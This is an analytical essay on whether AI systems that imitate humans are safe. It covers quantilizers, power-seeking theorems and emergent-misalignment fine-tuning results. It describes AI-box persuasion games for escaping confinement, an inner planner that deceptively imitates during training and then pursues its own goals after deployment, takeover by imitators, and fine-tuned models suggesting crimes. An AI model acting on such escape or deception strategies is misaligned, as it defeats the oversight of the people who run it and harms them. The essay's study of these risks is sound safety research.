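- Each copy of A in B comes from swapping outcomes, and the swaps leave C as a whole unchanged.
- "Most objectives" means most ways of rearranging each objective's values among the outcomes, not most of the objectives that designers would write.

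B can have more options than A and still not meet the requirement for copies. Suppose A contains one certain outcome, and B contains two gambles between two other outcomes. One gamble gives a 70% chance of the first and a 30% chance of the second, and the other reverses these odds. Neither gamble is a copy of the certain outcome. If two of the three outcomes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, the certain outcome is the best choice in two of the three possible arrangements.

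With q = 1, a quantilizer in the Pac-Man example ignores the objective and picks each ending a third of the time. It survives in two-thirds of runs even though it applies no selection. If 1,000 outcomes required taking control of something for every one that did not, the same rule would take control in 99.9% of runs. The density ratio is 1 in both cases, so the bound on expected harm still holds, but it doesn't make the rule safe because the base distribution is already dangerous.

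This changes when the base distribution is human. If people very rarely take control, a quantilizer does so at most 1/q times as often as they do, for every objective and every rearrangement of its values. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers only a uniform base distribution, so it does not conflict with this bound. Their result also does not apply to an exact imitator, because an exact imitator has no objective to swap.

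The uniform case also assumes a competent agent, because it concerns outcomes that the agent can reliably bring about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which far more screens are visible outside the first room than inside it. An agent that picks a random screen and knows how to reach it will usually leave the room. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the room for any of the rewards they consider, so nobody can retarget it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will tend to be more retargetable.

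A designer who samples random actions instead of outcomes gets mostly failures, and redrawing until a plan works brings back strong selection. Suppose that out of a million random plans, 999,990 achieve nothing, two do the job harmlessly and eight do it by seizing resources. A single draw does harm with a probability of eight in a million, but if the designer keeps drawing until a plan works, the chance of harm is 80%. Discarding the failures applies about 17 bits of selection, even though the designer never ranks the successful plans. For such a system to be safe, random plans that work must also be harmless, and it isn't enough that random plans in general usually are.

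Researchers dispute how much these theorems imply about real systems. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines their bearing on the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that anyone will build such agents. Designers do not choose objectives by shuffling values at random, and a carefully written objective may belong to the minority that favours modest outcomes. But for comparing the two explanations, it is enough that weak selection protects people only if the distribution it starts from is already tolerable.

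### Predictions that differ

Combining the two limits gives four kinds of system.

| | Weak search | Strong search |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow repertoire** | An exact imitator of a shop manager | A feed that ranks posts written by people to maximise engagement |
| **Wide repertoire** | A quantilizer with large q over all outcomes that a capable planner can reach | A powerful optimiser with an AUP penalty, choosing among all available actions |

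Comparing the imitator with the powerful optimiser cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict that the imitator is safer. The ranked feed is a better test because people wrote every post in it, so the repertoire explanation predicts that it will be about as harmless as the posts. Turner observes that machine learning gives advertisers stronger optimisation than ordinary A/B tests, which compare two versions of an advertisement. His example is Facebook, which uses machine learning to keep users engaged, and where many users struggle to log off. If the ranking causes this, rather than the posts, it is a mild real-world case of strong selection doing harm with human material.

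Conversely, the quantilizer over reachable outcomes may seek power for most objectives, by Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument, although someone who trusted weak search alone would expect it to be safe.

The explanations also differ about what will go wrong when a designer changes an imitator.

| Change | Failures expected if the repertoire provides the safety | Failures expected if bounded pressure provides it |
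|---|---|---|
| Higher fidelity | Only harmful acts that people commit themselves, even under hard search | The human's own failures at the human's own rate, and more of them once anything selects for a score |
| Longer running time | None if each step stays ordinary; strange overall behaviour if the whole run is longer than any human's | Gradual accumulation without selection; rapid growth in risk if the system selects at every step |
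| Stronger search over human-like steps | None | Ordinary steps that combine to exploit the score, as in the bookkeeping example |
| New kinds of action | Accidents even without any search, because human habits no longer apply | Few at first; many once the system selects among the new actions for a high score |

Both explanations imply that a more accurate imitator is safer when nobody modifies it, because it produces fewer outputs that no human would produce. They make different predictions about searching over its outputs. On the repertoire explanation, a sufficiently accurate imitator is a safe source of candidates for an unlimited search. On the pressure explanation, accuracy removes only the outputs that came from the model's errors. If two managers in a thousand would buy fake reviews, an accurate imitator will sometimes propose that too, and a strong search will still find it.

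The effect of running time depends on whether selection happens once or repeatedly. The budget of a tenth of a bit per step caps the density ratio at about 1,000 over 100 steps, but at about 10³⁰ over 1,000 steps. An imitator that runs ten times as long makes ten times as many decisions, but its density ratio stays at 1 as long as it copies the human exactly.

A researcher could test the last two rows by changing one limit at a time. In one experiment, the imitator keeps the same tools while a program uses a flawed score to pick the best of 10, then 100, then 1,000 of its plans. In the other, the researcher takes a single plan and gives the imitator tools that no human in its training data had used. A rise in harm in the first experiment would count against the repertoire explanation, and a rise in the second would count against the pressure explanation. Harm could well rise in both, since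 the fake reviews needed only selection among plans and the overnight repricing needed only an unfamiliar way of working.

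## Whether the imitated person's motives matter more than either limit

Both experiments would hold fixed the imitated manager's motives, which may matter more than tools or selection. A manager could ruin her customers with the shop's usual tools and very little planning, for instance by taking deposits on bicycles she never means to deliver, but few managers want to do that. On this rival view, an imitator is safe because it copies people who mostly do not want catastrophes, not because its repertoire is narrow or its search is weak.

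### Imitating a tyrant

The tyrant discussed under Houshalter's 2016 post was Adolf Hitler, and an AI that imitates him is a good test of the view that motives matter more than either limit. Hitler had human abilities, like anyone else the AI might imitate, and an exact imitator would search for plans no harder than he did. It would differ from an AI that imitates a nurse mainly in its aims.

Houshalter first answered that a designer could choose a good person to imitate, but also argued that even the Hitler imitator could be contained because its ability would be human-level. Asking it a question would be like writing Hitler a letter and reading his reply. The imitator would not plead for release, because the man it copies was not in a box. Its operators could also switch it off at any time.

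Other participants objected that Hitler took power in Germany within 13 years by human means. He did it largely by speaking and giving orders, which an AI could do without leaving its box, and someone slightly more able might do more harm. They also pointed to AI-box games, in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to talk another, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. The reported results suggest that a person can sometimes succeed. Houshalter replied that the gatekeeper has to listen for two hours in these games, and that Hitler could not seize power or start a world war if he appeared today.

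Houshalter's reply is convincing for a system that answers letters from sceptical operators, but much of the safety in that case comes from the operators. If an organisation carried out the same imitator's orders, human-level search would be enough to cause atrocities, as it was in the 1940s.

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the human it imitates. Limiting selection controls the multiplier, 1/q, but the human's motives help determine the expected harm. If a tyrant would cause a catastrophe in one of every hundred decisions, the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows a catastrophe in every decision, and even an exact imitator would cause one in every hundred.

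### Only as goal-directed as a human

AI safety researchers have also debated whether an agent is safer if it is only as goal-directed as a human. In one online exchange, a participant gave an imitator as an example of an agent that does not pursue goals. Another objected that people do pursue goals, so an imitator must plan in much the same way to predict what they would do in a new situation. The first agreed that an imitator would be as goal-directed as people are, but thought this was already an improvement on a system that pursues one goal as hard as it can.

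The first participant also predicted that an imitator might seek resources less than the human does. If the imitator found a new kind of resource, it would take it only when confident that the human would, and would otherwise look for more evidence. This assumes the imitator can detect its own uncertainty and can watch or ask the human. The participant conceded that a system trained by the usual methods would extrapolate somehow, and might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it.

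An imitator can also keep a motive that the person has given up. If the bicycle shop's manager decides to close the business, an imitator whose training has ended will keep trying to increase sales, while one that still learns from her will help close it.

Another participant suggested two reasons why humans might behave more safely than a system that optimises for human approval. People may not search hard enough to find plans they would misjudge, or the process that generates their ideas may rarely produce such plans. These are the pressure and repertoire explanations applied to a single mind. They count against the view that good motives are sufficient, because a well-meaning person who could search much harder might find a disastrous plan and sincerely approve of it.

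### Byrnes on inherited dispositions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human social instincts, argues in detail that imitation passes on human motives. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he starts with an AI that can found companies or make scientific discoveries. Random actions would almost never achieve these things, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks that in practice either the AI is a consequentialist, meaning that it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, or it imitates skilled humans.

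He expects a consequentialist AI to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. If they penalise lying, for example, the AI learns to avoid getting caught. He does not expect imitators to be ruthless, because the humans they copy are not.

According to *Foom & Doom 2*, a language model learns during pretraining to predict the next piece of text, and it then outputs what it would have predicted, so observations of what people do turn directly into behaviour. Byrnes argues that human-like desires and habits come with the behaviour because they underlie it. A planner trained by reward uses the same observations differently. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some. Watching people be kind would likewise teach it what kindness achieves without making it want to be kind.

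Byrnes describes one such human motive in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. People feel good when others approve of them, and when they imagine that others would. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward, and thinks it explains why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. Language models show some of the same behaviour, which he attributes to imitation. He expects reward-driven planners to lack Approval Reward unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

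He estimates that about 99% of current language models' competent behaviour comes from imitation. In a partly invented example, the probability that a model produces a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after reward training. On these figures, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and reward training about 8. But reward training's small share does not show that human motives survive it, because eight bits could also raise the frequency of fraud from 0.1% of attempts to 30%.

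One commenter replied that reward training on top of imitation might produce a planner with human-like goals. People plan and invent things without being ruthless, and a model might learn that restraint from them. Byrnes doubts that the restraint would last if a model kept learning on its own far beyond the human record. Another commenter argued against the first that even people who are not sociopaths often become ruthless when they hold power. Byrnes took no position on whether absolute power corrupts, but suggested looking at the history of people who had it. If it does corrupt, an imitator could inherit good motives that fail when they matter most, much as the sceptic in *Just Imitate Humans?* feared.

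Byrnes also concedes that a model may generalise from its data in ways no human would, and that much of the data is fiction. A model trained on novels learns to write villains as well as decent people.

### Narrow bad examples and broad bad behaviour

Comparing language models with reward-driven planners has the same weakness as comparing an imitator with a penalised optimiser, because two things differ at once in each comparison. The planner lacks human motives and also searches harder. A better test would change whom a model imitates without adding search. Experiments on emergent misalignment come close to this.

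Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This fine-tuning is still imitation, because it makes the example answers more probable and does not score answers by what would happen if somebody acted on them.

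Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned a model on each set and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

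A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the fine-tuning did more than weaken learned refusals.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open-weight models, with 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of three subjects. They asked each model eight open questions 30 times and had another model grade the replies. The table shows the share of replies that were both coherent and misaligned.

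| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

After fine-tuning on good answers in the same subjects, the rate never exceeded 0.42%, or one reply in 240.

The effect depends on how the model is trained, though. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, with ordinary chat data mixed in. Only one became significantly misaligned, at 18% (plus or minus 8 points), and the paper attributes the low rates to the chat data. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code.

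### A change of character

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components, called features, that people can try to interpret. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened several features associated with misaligned characters. They called the most influential one the toxic persona. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

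Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, far more often than fine-tuning had. They also picked features at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most, and these almost never had this effect. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, they found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

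A hypothetical example shows how a change of character could spread from one subject to others. Suppose a model treats its training examples as the work of one author, and starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the author means well. A well-meaning author gives harmful repair advice in 1% of answers, and a malicious author does so in 50%. Each harmful answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after three the odds are about 125 to 1 that the author is malicious. The model then answers questions about money and politics as that author would. A real model does not update this neatly, and could also infer that the author is ignorant rather than malicious.

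Two other findings fit the idea that the bad characters existed before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues produced misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that training may have drawn on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

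It is less clear how far this applies to an imitator of real people, because language models wrote the bad examples in these datasets. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues did not reliably get the effect by fine-tuning models on the villainous web documents, but they did after a language model had turned the same content into questions and answers. They conclude that the format or the machine-written phrasing is important. A designer who trains on real managers' records may therefore face a smaller risk than the table suggests, although a few dishonest managers who answer customers' questions would supply data in the question-and-answer format.

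### What the two explanations miss

The Llama model gave 55 misaligned replies in 240 after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, compared with one in 240 after fine-tuning on good advice. If the model trained on good advice is the base distribution, malicious replies have a density ratio of about 55, or nearly six bits, though this figure is rough because the baseline rests on a single reply. Nothing had selected replies for their results. If the designer instead uses the model trained on bad advice as the base, the measured selection is zero, even though almost a quarter of its replies are malicious.

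The designer would not have foreseen the problem by looking at the repertoire either. If the repertoire includes any text with a nonzero probability, it never changed, since both models give some probability to almost any text. If it includes only behaviour with a probability of at least 1%, it grew to include malicious replies. But the new examples contained only bad medical advice, so a list of the behaviour in them would not have included anything else.

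A defender of either explanation can answer that the base distribution changed, and that neither limit ensures safety when the base is bad. The defender would be right, but would also be conceding that safety depends on whom the system imitates. Still, the experiments do not show that bad motives are enough for a catastrophe. They measured what models wrote, and suggesting a bank robbery takes no more ability than suggesting a second job. Bad aims made the models' answers more harmful without making the models better at planning, much as Houshalter said of the imitated tyrant.

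### Why the human repertoire is narrow

Motives also help explain why the human repertoire is narrow, since people are unable to commit some disastrous acts and unwilling to commit others. The main reason a manager doesn't crash the stock market is that she has no idea how. She could easily keep her customers' deposits, but she doesn't, mainly because of her motives, including her fear of prison.

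The distinction between inability and unwillingness matters when a designer gives an imitator new tools, because the imitator may become able to do something it is still unwilling to do. If it has learned a manager's dislike of losing money, it may check an unfamiliar pricing tool before relying on it, even though no manager in its records ever used one. The repertoire explanation gives no reason to expect this caution. The assistant that repriced the shop's stock overnight had learned to do so from automated programs, which had no dislike of losing money for it to copy.

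Good motives protect much less once something selects among the imitator's outputs. Nearly all the managers in the fake-review example are honest, but a program that picks the most lucrative of 1,000 imitated plans is also selecting which manager to imitate. The designer could remove the dishonest managers from the training data, if anyone can identify them, or have an imitation of an honest manager choose among the plans instead of a program that ranks them only by revenue.

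## What happens when imitators become more capable

An imitation of an honest manager is only as capable as she is, and designers will usually want more capability. An imitator can become more capable by copying people more closely, averaging out many people's mistakes so that it outperforms each of them, or running faster and in more copies. It may also learn to plan inside the network instead of only reproducing the results of human planning.

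### Closer copies

Under both explanations, an imitator that copies humans more closely is safer, as long as nobody selects among its outputs. But designers usually measure closeness on recorded situations, so they miss the errors that compound once the imitator acts.

For robots and other systems that move continuously, errors can compound far more than Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound suggests. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which disturbances die away exponentially fast and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. It proves that in some of these systems, any imitator that is also smooth and predictable makes much larger errors in use than on the expert's data, and that the gap grows exponentially with the length of the task.

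Suppose a robot arm starts a thousandth of a millimetre off course and the error doubles at every step. The arm is off by about a millimetre after 10 steps and about a metre after 20. Making the robot ten times as accurate on the recordings delays this by only three or four steps. The theorem shows that such systems exist, not that they are common, and it may not apply to an imitator whose form is very different from the expert's. It also doesn't cover the bicycle shop's assistant, which chooses among separate actions such as sending an email. For a machine that moves, though, low error on the recordings is weak evidence that the imitator will stay within the human repertoire.

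### Better than the people it learned from

An imitator can outperform everyone it imitates, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed with chess. Their theory starts with a perfect imitator of k experts who contribute equally to the training data. It learns the average of their behaviour,

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x),$$

where f_i(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives output y in situation x. Its score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them.

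This changes if the designer lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how random the samples are. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while at a temperature near zero the system almost always gives the most probable output. Lowering the temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the experts.

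Suppose that in one position 40% of players find the best move, and 10% choose each of six blunders. A faithful imitator finds the best move 40% of the time. Sampled at a temperature of 0.5, it does so about 73% of the time, and at 0.001 almost always.

The researchers took about a billion chess games from the website Lichess and trained separate networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The networks learned to predict the text of the game records, without seeing a board or being given the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

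Most of the gain came from a few positions. In 100 games by the 1000-rated network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its Stockfish-estimated chance of winning by an average of 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players may play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. If they blunder in different ways, picking the most likely move removes the blunders, as a majority vote would.

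Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' choices did become less varied as the rating cap rose. But the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a network of this size, playing without a board, may reach its limit at about 1500.

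Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the idea that lowering the temperature removes errors, but it does not show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training data.

### What a vote selects for

In the example position, always playing the best move has a density ratio of 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. If all 40 moves of a game were like this, the total would be about 53 bits. No 1000-rated player has ever played such a game, and by the measure used for quantilizers, selection this strong removes any guarantee. But a low temperature selects moves by how common they are, not by how likely they are to win. This helps in chess because good moves are more common than any particular blunder.

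The same setting would make the bicycle shop safer in one respect, because it removes less common faults. Managers most often choose to email lapsed customers, so at a temperature near zero the assistant always sends the emails and never buys fake reviews. But the setting also makes a fault universal if that fault is the most common choice. Suppose that, of 1,000 managers short of cash, 400 would pay their suppliers late and the other 600 would split evenly among a dozen honest remedies. The assistant would then pay late every time.

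The quantilizer's bound allows for the worst case, in which selection makes harmful actions more likely. This is sensible for a search guided by a flawed revenue forecast, but often too pessimistic for a vote.

An imitator that combines specialists' skills is more worrying than one that only avoids human blunders. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if each expert acts well in one area and at random elsewhere, a low-temperature imitator can act well in all of their areas. Some disasters are out of reach because no single person knows enough chemistry, finance and logistics to cause them. An imitator that has learned from specialists in all three may not have that limit, so safety would depend more on whether the people it copies would be willing to cause such a disaster.

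The paper warns against treating its results as evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond any human expert. That is fair, but a plan can be beyond every individual expert even if each step is one that at least one expert knows how to carry out.

### Faster imitators and more of them

Suppose the shop's manager makes 50 decisions a day and one in a million ruins a customer, which happens about once in 55 years. A thousand exact copies of her, each working a hundred times as fast, would make five million decisions a day and ruin about five customers. The copies are exactly as likely as she is to make any given decision (a density ratio of 1), and every decision is within her repertoire. Both explanations correctly imply that each decision is as safe as hers, but neither implies a limit on the total harm.

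Copies also make the same mistakes. If a thousand different managers face the same misleading invoice, some will notice and warn the others, whereas a thousand copies of one manager may all pay it. No manager has ever been one of a thousand copies, so the training data don't show how she would behave in that position.

Cohen and Hutter make a simple argument that an imitator that took control of humanity would be easy to distinguish from any human, since no human has ever done so. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that no human has ever been able to, so nobody has data on what people would do if they suddenly could. The critic thought some would certainly choose to rule over everyone else.

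Someone replied that very few people would want human extinction even if they had total control. They added that there would be many imitators, and none would become nearly omnipotent overnight, so each would limit what the others could do. The point about extinction is convincing, but it doesn't rule out tyranny. The point about numbers is weaker if most imitators are copies of the same model, because they would share dispositions.

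The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, mainly because it seemed unlikely to give an AI such power. That reason weakens as imitators become more capable.

### Predicting what nobody could produce on demand

A perfect imitator of a person has that person's abilities, but a perfect predictor of text may need more. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting all the text on the internet would take more intelligence than its smartest author has. His example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone can write the list by multiplying primes, but a predictor would have to factor each product.

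Someone can add to such a list by picking two primes, say 83 and 97, multiplying them, and writing the product, 8,051, before the primes. A predictor gets 8,051 first and has to work out the factors. With primes hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer can still produce the entry easily, but no known method would let a predictor running on that computer find the factors in a reasonable time.

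The example shows that "what a human would output in the same situation" can mean two things. A person given only the long product would almost never write the correct factors, but documents that contain the product followed by two factors nearly always have the correct ones. A perfect text predictor has a density ratio of 1 relative to those documents and an enormous ratio relative to the person. A quantilizer that used this predictor as its base distribution would therefore have abilities that no human has, and the human's track record would not limit its expected harm.

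Much ordinary text has the same structure, because people write it after learning how things turned out. A report on a drug trial describes the patients and then gives the result, which its authors already knew. To predict the result from the description alone, a model would have to forecast the trial.

We can't infer how much of the full task a model will master from how difficult the task is. Suppose one character in a billion is a digit of a factor that nobody could work out from the product. Guessing each of these digits at random adds about 3.3 bits of loss, so never learning to factor raises a model's average loss by only about 3.3 billionths of a bit per character, and training puts very little pressure on it to learn. Useful forecasting skills apply to far more text, so they are more likely to develop.

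Yudkowsky also infers that such models will probably not think like humans, because their task is different from being human, and harder. One critic accepted that the task does not stop at human level but rejected parts of Yudkowsky's reasoning about how the models will think. If Yudkowsky is right, a model could match people on familiar text and still behave unlike them in new situations, which is also the concern behind David Krueger's argument about planning.

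### A planner without the human's limits

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning. But we shouldn't expect the model to learn that process exactly, so it may become a planner with somewhat different aims. For example, the human might care only about the near future, or stop caring about further gains beyond some point, while the AI infers goals without these limits.

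Suppose the shop's manager values revenue up to 100,000 a year and nothing above that. Every plan in her records brings in less than 100,000, so a planner that maximised revenue without a cap would have made the same choices. She then has to choose between a safe plan that brings in 90,000 and a gamble with a 1% chance of 50 million and otherwise nothing. To her, the gamble is worth 1% of 100,000, or 1,000, so she takes the safe plan. The uncapped planner values the gamble at 500,000 and takes it. The uncapped planner's rule is also shorter, and learning methods often favour simpler rules when both fit the data equally well.

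Tests on the manager's usual decisions would not reveal the extra optimisation pressure, because it appears only when somebody offers the imitator an option outside the range of the records.

Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He listed several possible reasons for doubt, including that a rough approximation may be good enough and that designers could restrict the model to keep it from learning to plan.

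Cohen and Hutter respond to a stronger version of the argument, in which the imitator models some human actions as optimal pursuit of a goal. It then pursues that goal optimally itself, which includes taking over the world to make sure the goal is achieved. They reply that no human has ever planned that way, and that even a researcher who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from such a planner. A model also has to fit the whole dataset, and a rule under which people act like humans in most situations but optimally in a few is more complicated than one under which they always act like humans.

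They also consider the worry that a messy learning system might settle on an explanation only close to the right one. They answer that training judges each explanation by how well it fits the data, not by how well similar explanations fit. If a small change to the model would explain the data better, an advanced learner will probably make it.

This is convincing against an imitator that plans optimally everywhere, since almost everything people do is evidence against it. It is less convincing against the unlimited planner in the shop, which fits the manager's records perfectly and so leaves no error for training to correct. More varied data would help, such as records of other managers who turned down large gambles, or conversations in which people explain that they already have enough. But some human limits matter only when the stakes are larger than anyone has faced, and no record of past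 behaviour can test those.

### A planning routine with nothing to control

Yudkowsky made a related argument on Twitter in January 2023. He argued that if a system can simulate a human planning how to reach a goal, then the system contains the ability to plan. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the argument, this planning routine would then find that it could best achieve its ends by gaining control over people, and would do so.

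They reply that a planning routine must be given a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. In their example, the routine plans how to manufacture computers by typing emails and using a bank account. It outputs a list of keystrokes, and no computers get made unless something else sends the emails and spends the money. The routine would affect the world directly only if its available actions were writing values into the memory of the machine it runs on. An imitator doesn't need to give it that task, because humans don't plan in terms of such actions. They add that an imitator needs only the sort of planning that humans do, which is fairly good but a bit lazy.

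The distinction between computing a plan and carrying it out is sound, and it applies to an imitator that only predicts text for someone to read. It gives less protection when the imitator works as an agent, because a program then sends whatever emails the imitator writes. The plan an agent carries out should be the one the imitated human would have followed, but this depends on whether its planning routine works as human planning does. That brings back Krueger's argument and the question of whether the data reveal every limit that matters.

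Cohen and Hutter also discuss a scenario from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a text imitator concludes that it is the AI in a story about a superintelligence and continues the plot. They reply that a human author can write that the character takes over the world but cannot write a plan that would work. Their reply holds when the model is predicting what an author would invent, but not for every document, since some texts, such as the list of primes, contain answers that a reader could not have worked out.

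In a third scenario, based on a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a planner inside the network knows that it is in training. It lets the network imitate well so that training will not change it, and pursues its own goals after deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples concern systems trained by reward. For an imitator, they see two obstacles:

- Like the attention-directing component in Yudkowsky's earlier argument, the planner has no need to model effects beyond its own computation.
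- During training, the planner does nothing except approve the output of the part that predicts the human. A component that always answered "yes" would do as well, so training should gradually replace the planner with something more useful.

They are less certain about replacement because it depends on how the network is built, and the planner and the predictor might share parameters. Replacement is a strong objection only when the planner contributes nothing to accuracy, because training would favour keeping a planner that helps the network predict people.

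### Whether the imitation or the optimisation comes first

In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano distinguished two ways an imitator could contain an optimiser. The system may optimise because it imitates people who optimise, or it may imitate people because an optimiser inside it has found that doing so serves its objective. Yudkowsky expected the second to happen in powerful systems trained on human thought. Christiano agreed that it could, but thought Yudkowsky had given little argument about when it would.

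Suppose the shop's assistant compares suppliers. It might do so because it imitates the manager, in which case it stops when she would and inherits her limits on repertoire and search. Or it might be optimising for an objective of its own, and imitate her because doing so currently serves that objective. Both kinds of assistant could have a density ratio of 1 in every test, but the second has no reason to keep to her limits once imitating her no longer serves its objective.

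Christiano thought existing language models were clearly closer to the first assistant. They were much easier to get to solve problems by having them imitate people solving problems than by giving them prediction tasks that required the solution. He counted each stronger model that followed this pattern as weak evidence that the change would come later than Yudkowsky might expect. Superhuman results could also come before the change, for instance from a fast imitation of a person or a plan that uses a human-level imitator as a component.

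Another participant expected the change because a planner that works out what people are like from general knowledge, such as how evolution shaped them, might be a simpler hypothesis than a model that contains a faithful copy of a human brain, which is very complicated. This participant expected the change to happen before AI systems could reason about human brains in that way, but could not turn this into a concrete milestone. A critic replied that such simple programs may take a long time to run, whereas a trained network has limited computation for each output.

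Newer models provide less direct evidence about pure imitation. According to *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), all the leading language models of the time were purely predictive models that had then been trained with reward. If such a model plans towards a goal, imitation may not be the cause.

### Learning over years

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that pure imitation can produce the ability to keep learning in the way that turns a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert. He compares this learning to the way AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, changes over a million games against itself. Systems like this permanently adjust their weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, and later learning builds on earlier learning.

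He imagines a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that watches another program learn the video game Breakout. The program starts with random moves and improves over a million rounds of practice while the transformer learns to predict what it will do. The designer then freezes the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program's improvement, the transformer would have to reproduce, in its temporary internal activity, the effects of millions of changes to another network's weights. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could discover the program's real learning method, but a transformer can only find the closest match it can compute.

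An imitator might reproduce a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying mathematics that its training data cover. But Byrnes thinks it could not reproduce the learning itself well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a new field.

The most detailed reply was that a language model can write notes to itself. Each word it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a conclusion that took many layers to reach is available at the start of the next computation. Byrnes answered with the example of a model that has never seen linear algebra and receives several textbooks on it in its prompt. He predicts that it could not solve hard new problems, because each computation starts with the same weights and has to work out every unfamiliar concept again. The model would have the same difficulty with its own notes. The other participant agreed that current models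 would fail, but thought that longer contexts and reward training might let future models write useful notes. Byrnes says that nobody has done the experiment.

Another commenter attributed the problem to the architecture rather than to imitation. A transformer can carry out only about as many learning steps in one pass as it has layers, however it was trained. But a network with a suitable kind of memory might learn a general learning rule by imitation.

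One commenter offered an apparent counterexample in which a model trained on another agent's learning history seemed to surpass that agent. Byrnes pointed out that the model had probably seen later records in which the agent improved, and the commenter conceded that the graph offered as evidence did not settle the question. Byrnes suggested that a better test would be to cut off the records well before the agent finishes improving and see whether the imitator keeps improving anyway.

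### What continual learning does to the safety argument

If Byrnes is right, designers who want an AI that can spend years on new problems will have to add some other way of learning. They could then no longer infer that the system is safe because it began as an imitator. In his example, a Pac-Man player that starts by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, and then learns from the game's score, would soon stop being kind. The added learning selects for a score and lets the player discover tactics that no human demonstrated, so it relaxes the limits on both optimisation pressure and repertoire.

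Byrnes was arguing there with a defender of imitation who wanted to avoid any such added objective. The defender proposed training a system only to imitate people, but over much longer periods, so that it would learn because people learn, and in the way they do. Byrnes asked how this differed from imitating AlphaZero's progress from a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, to 3500. The defender thought existing methods could not do this, but future imitators could if they had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero did.

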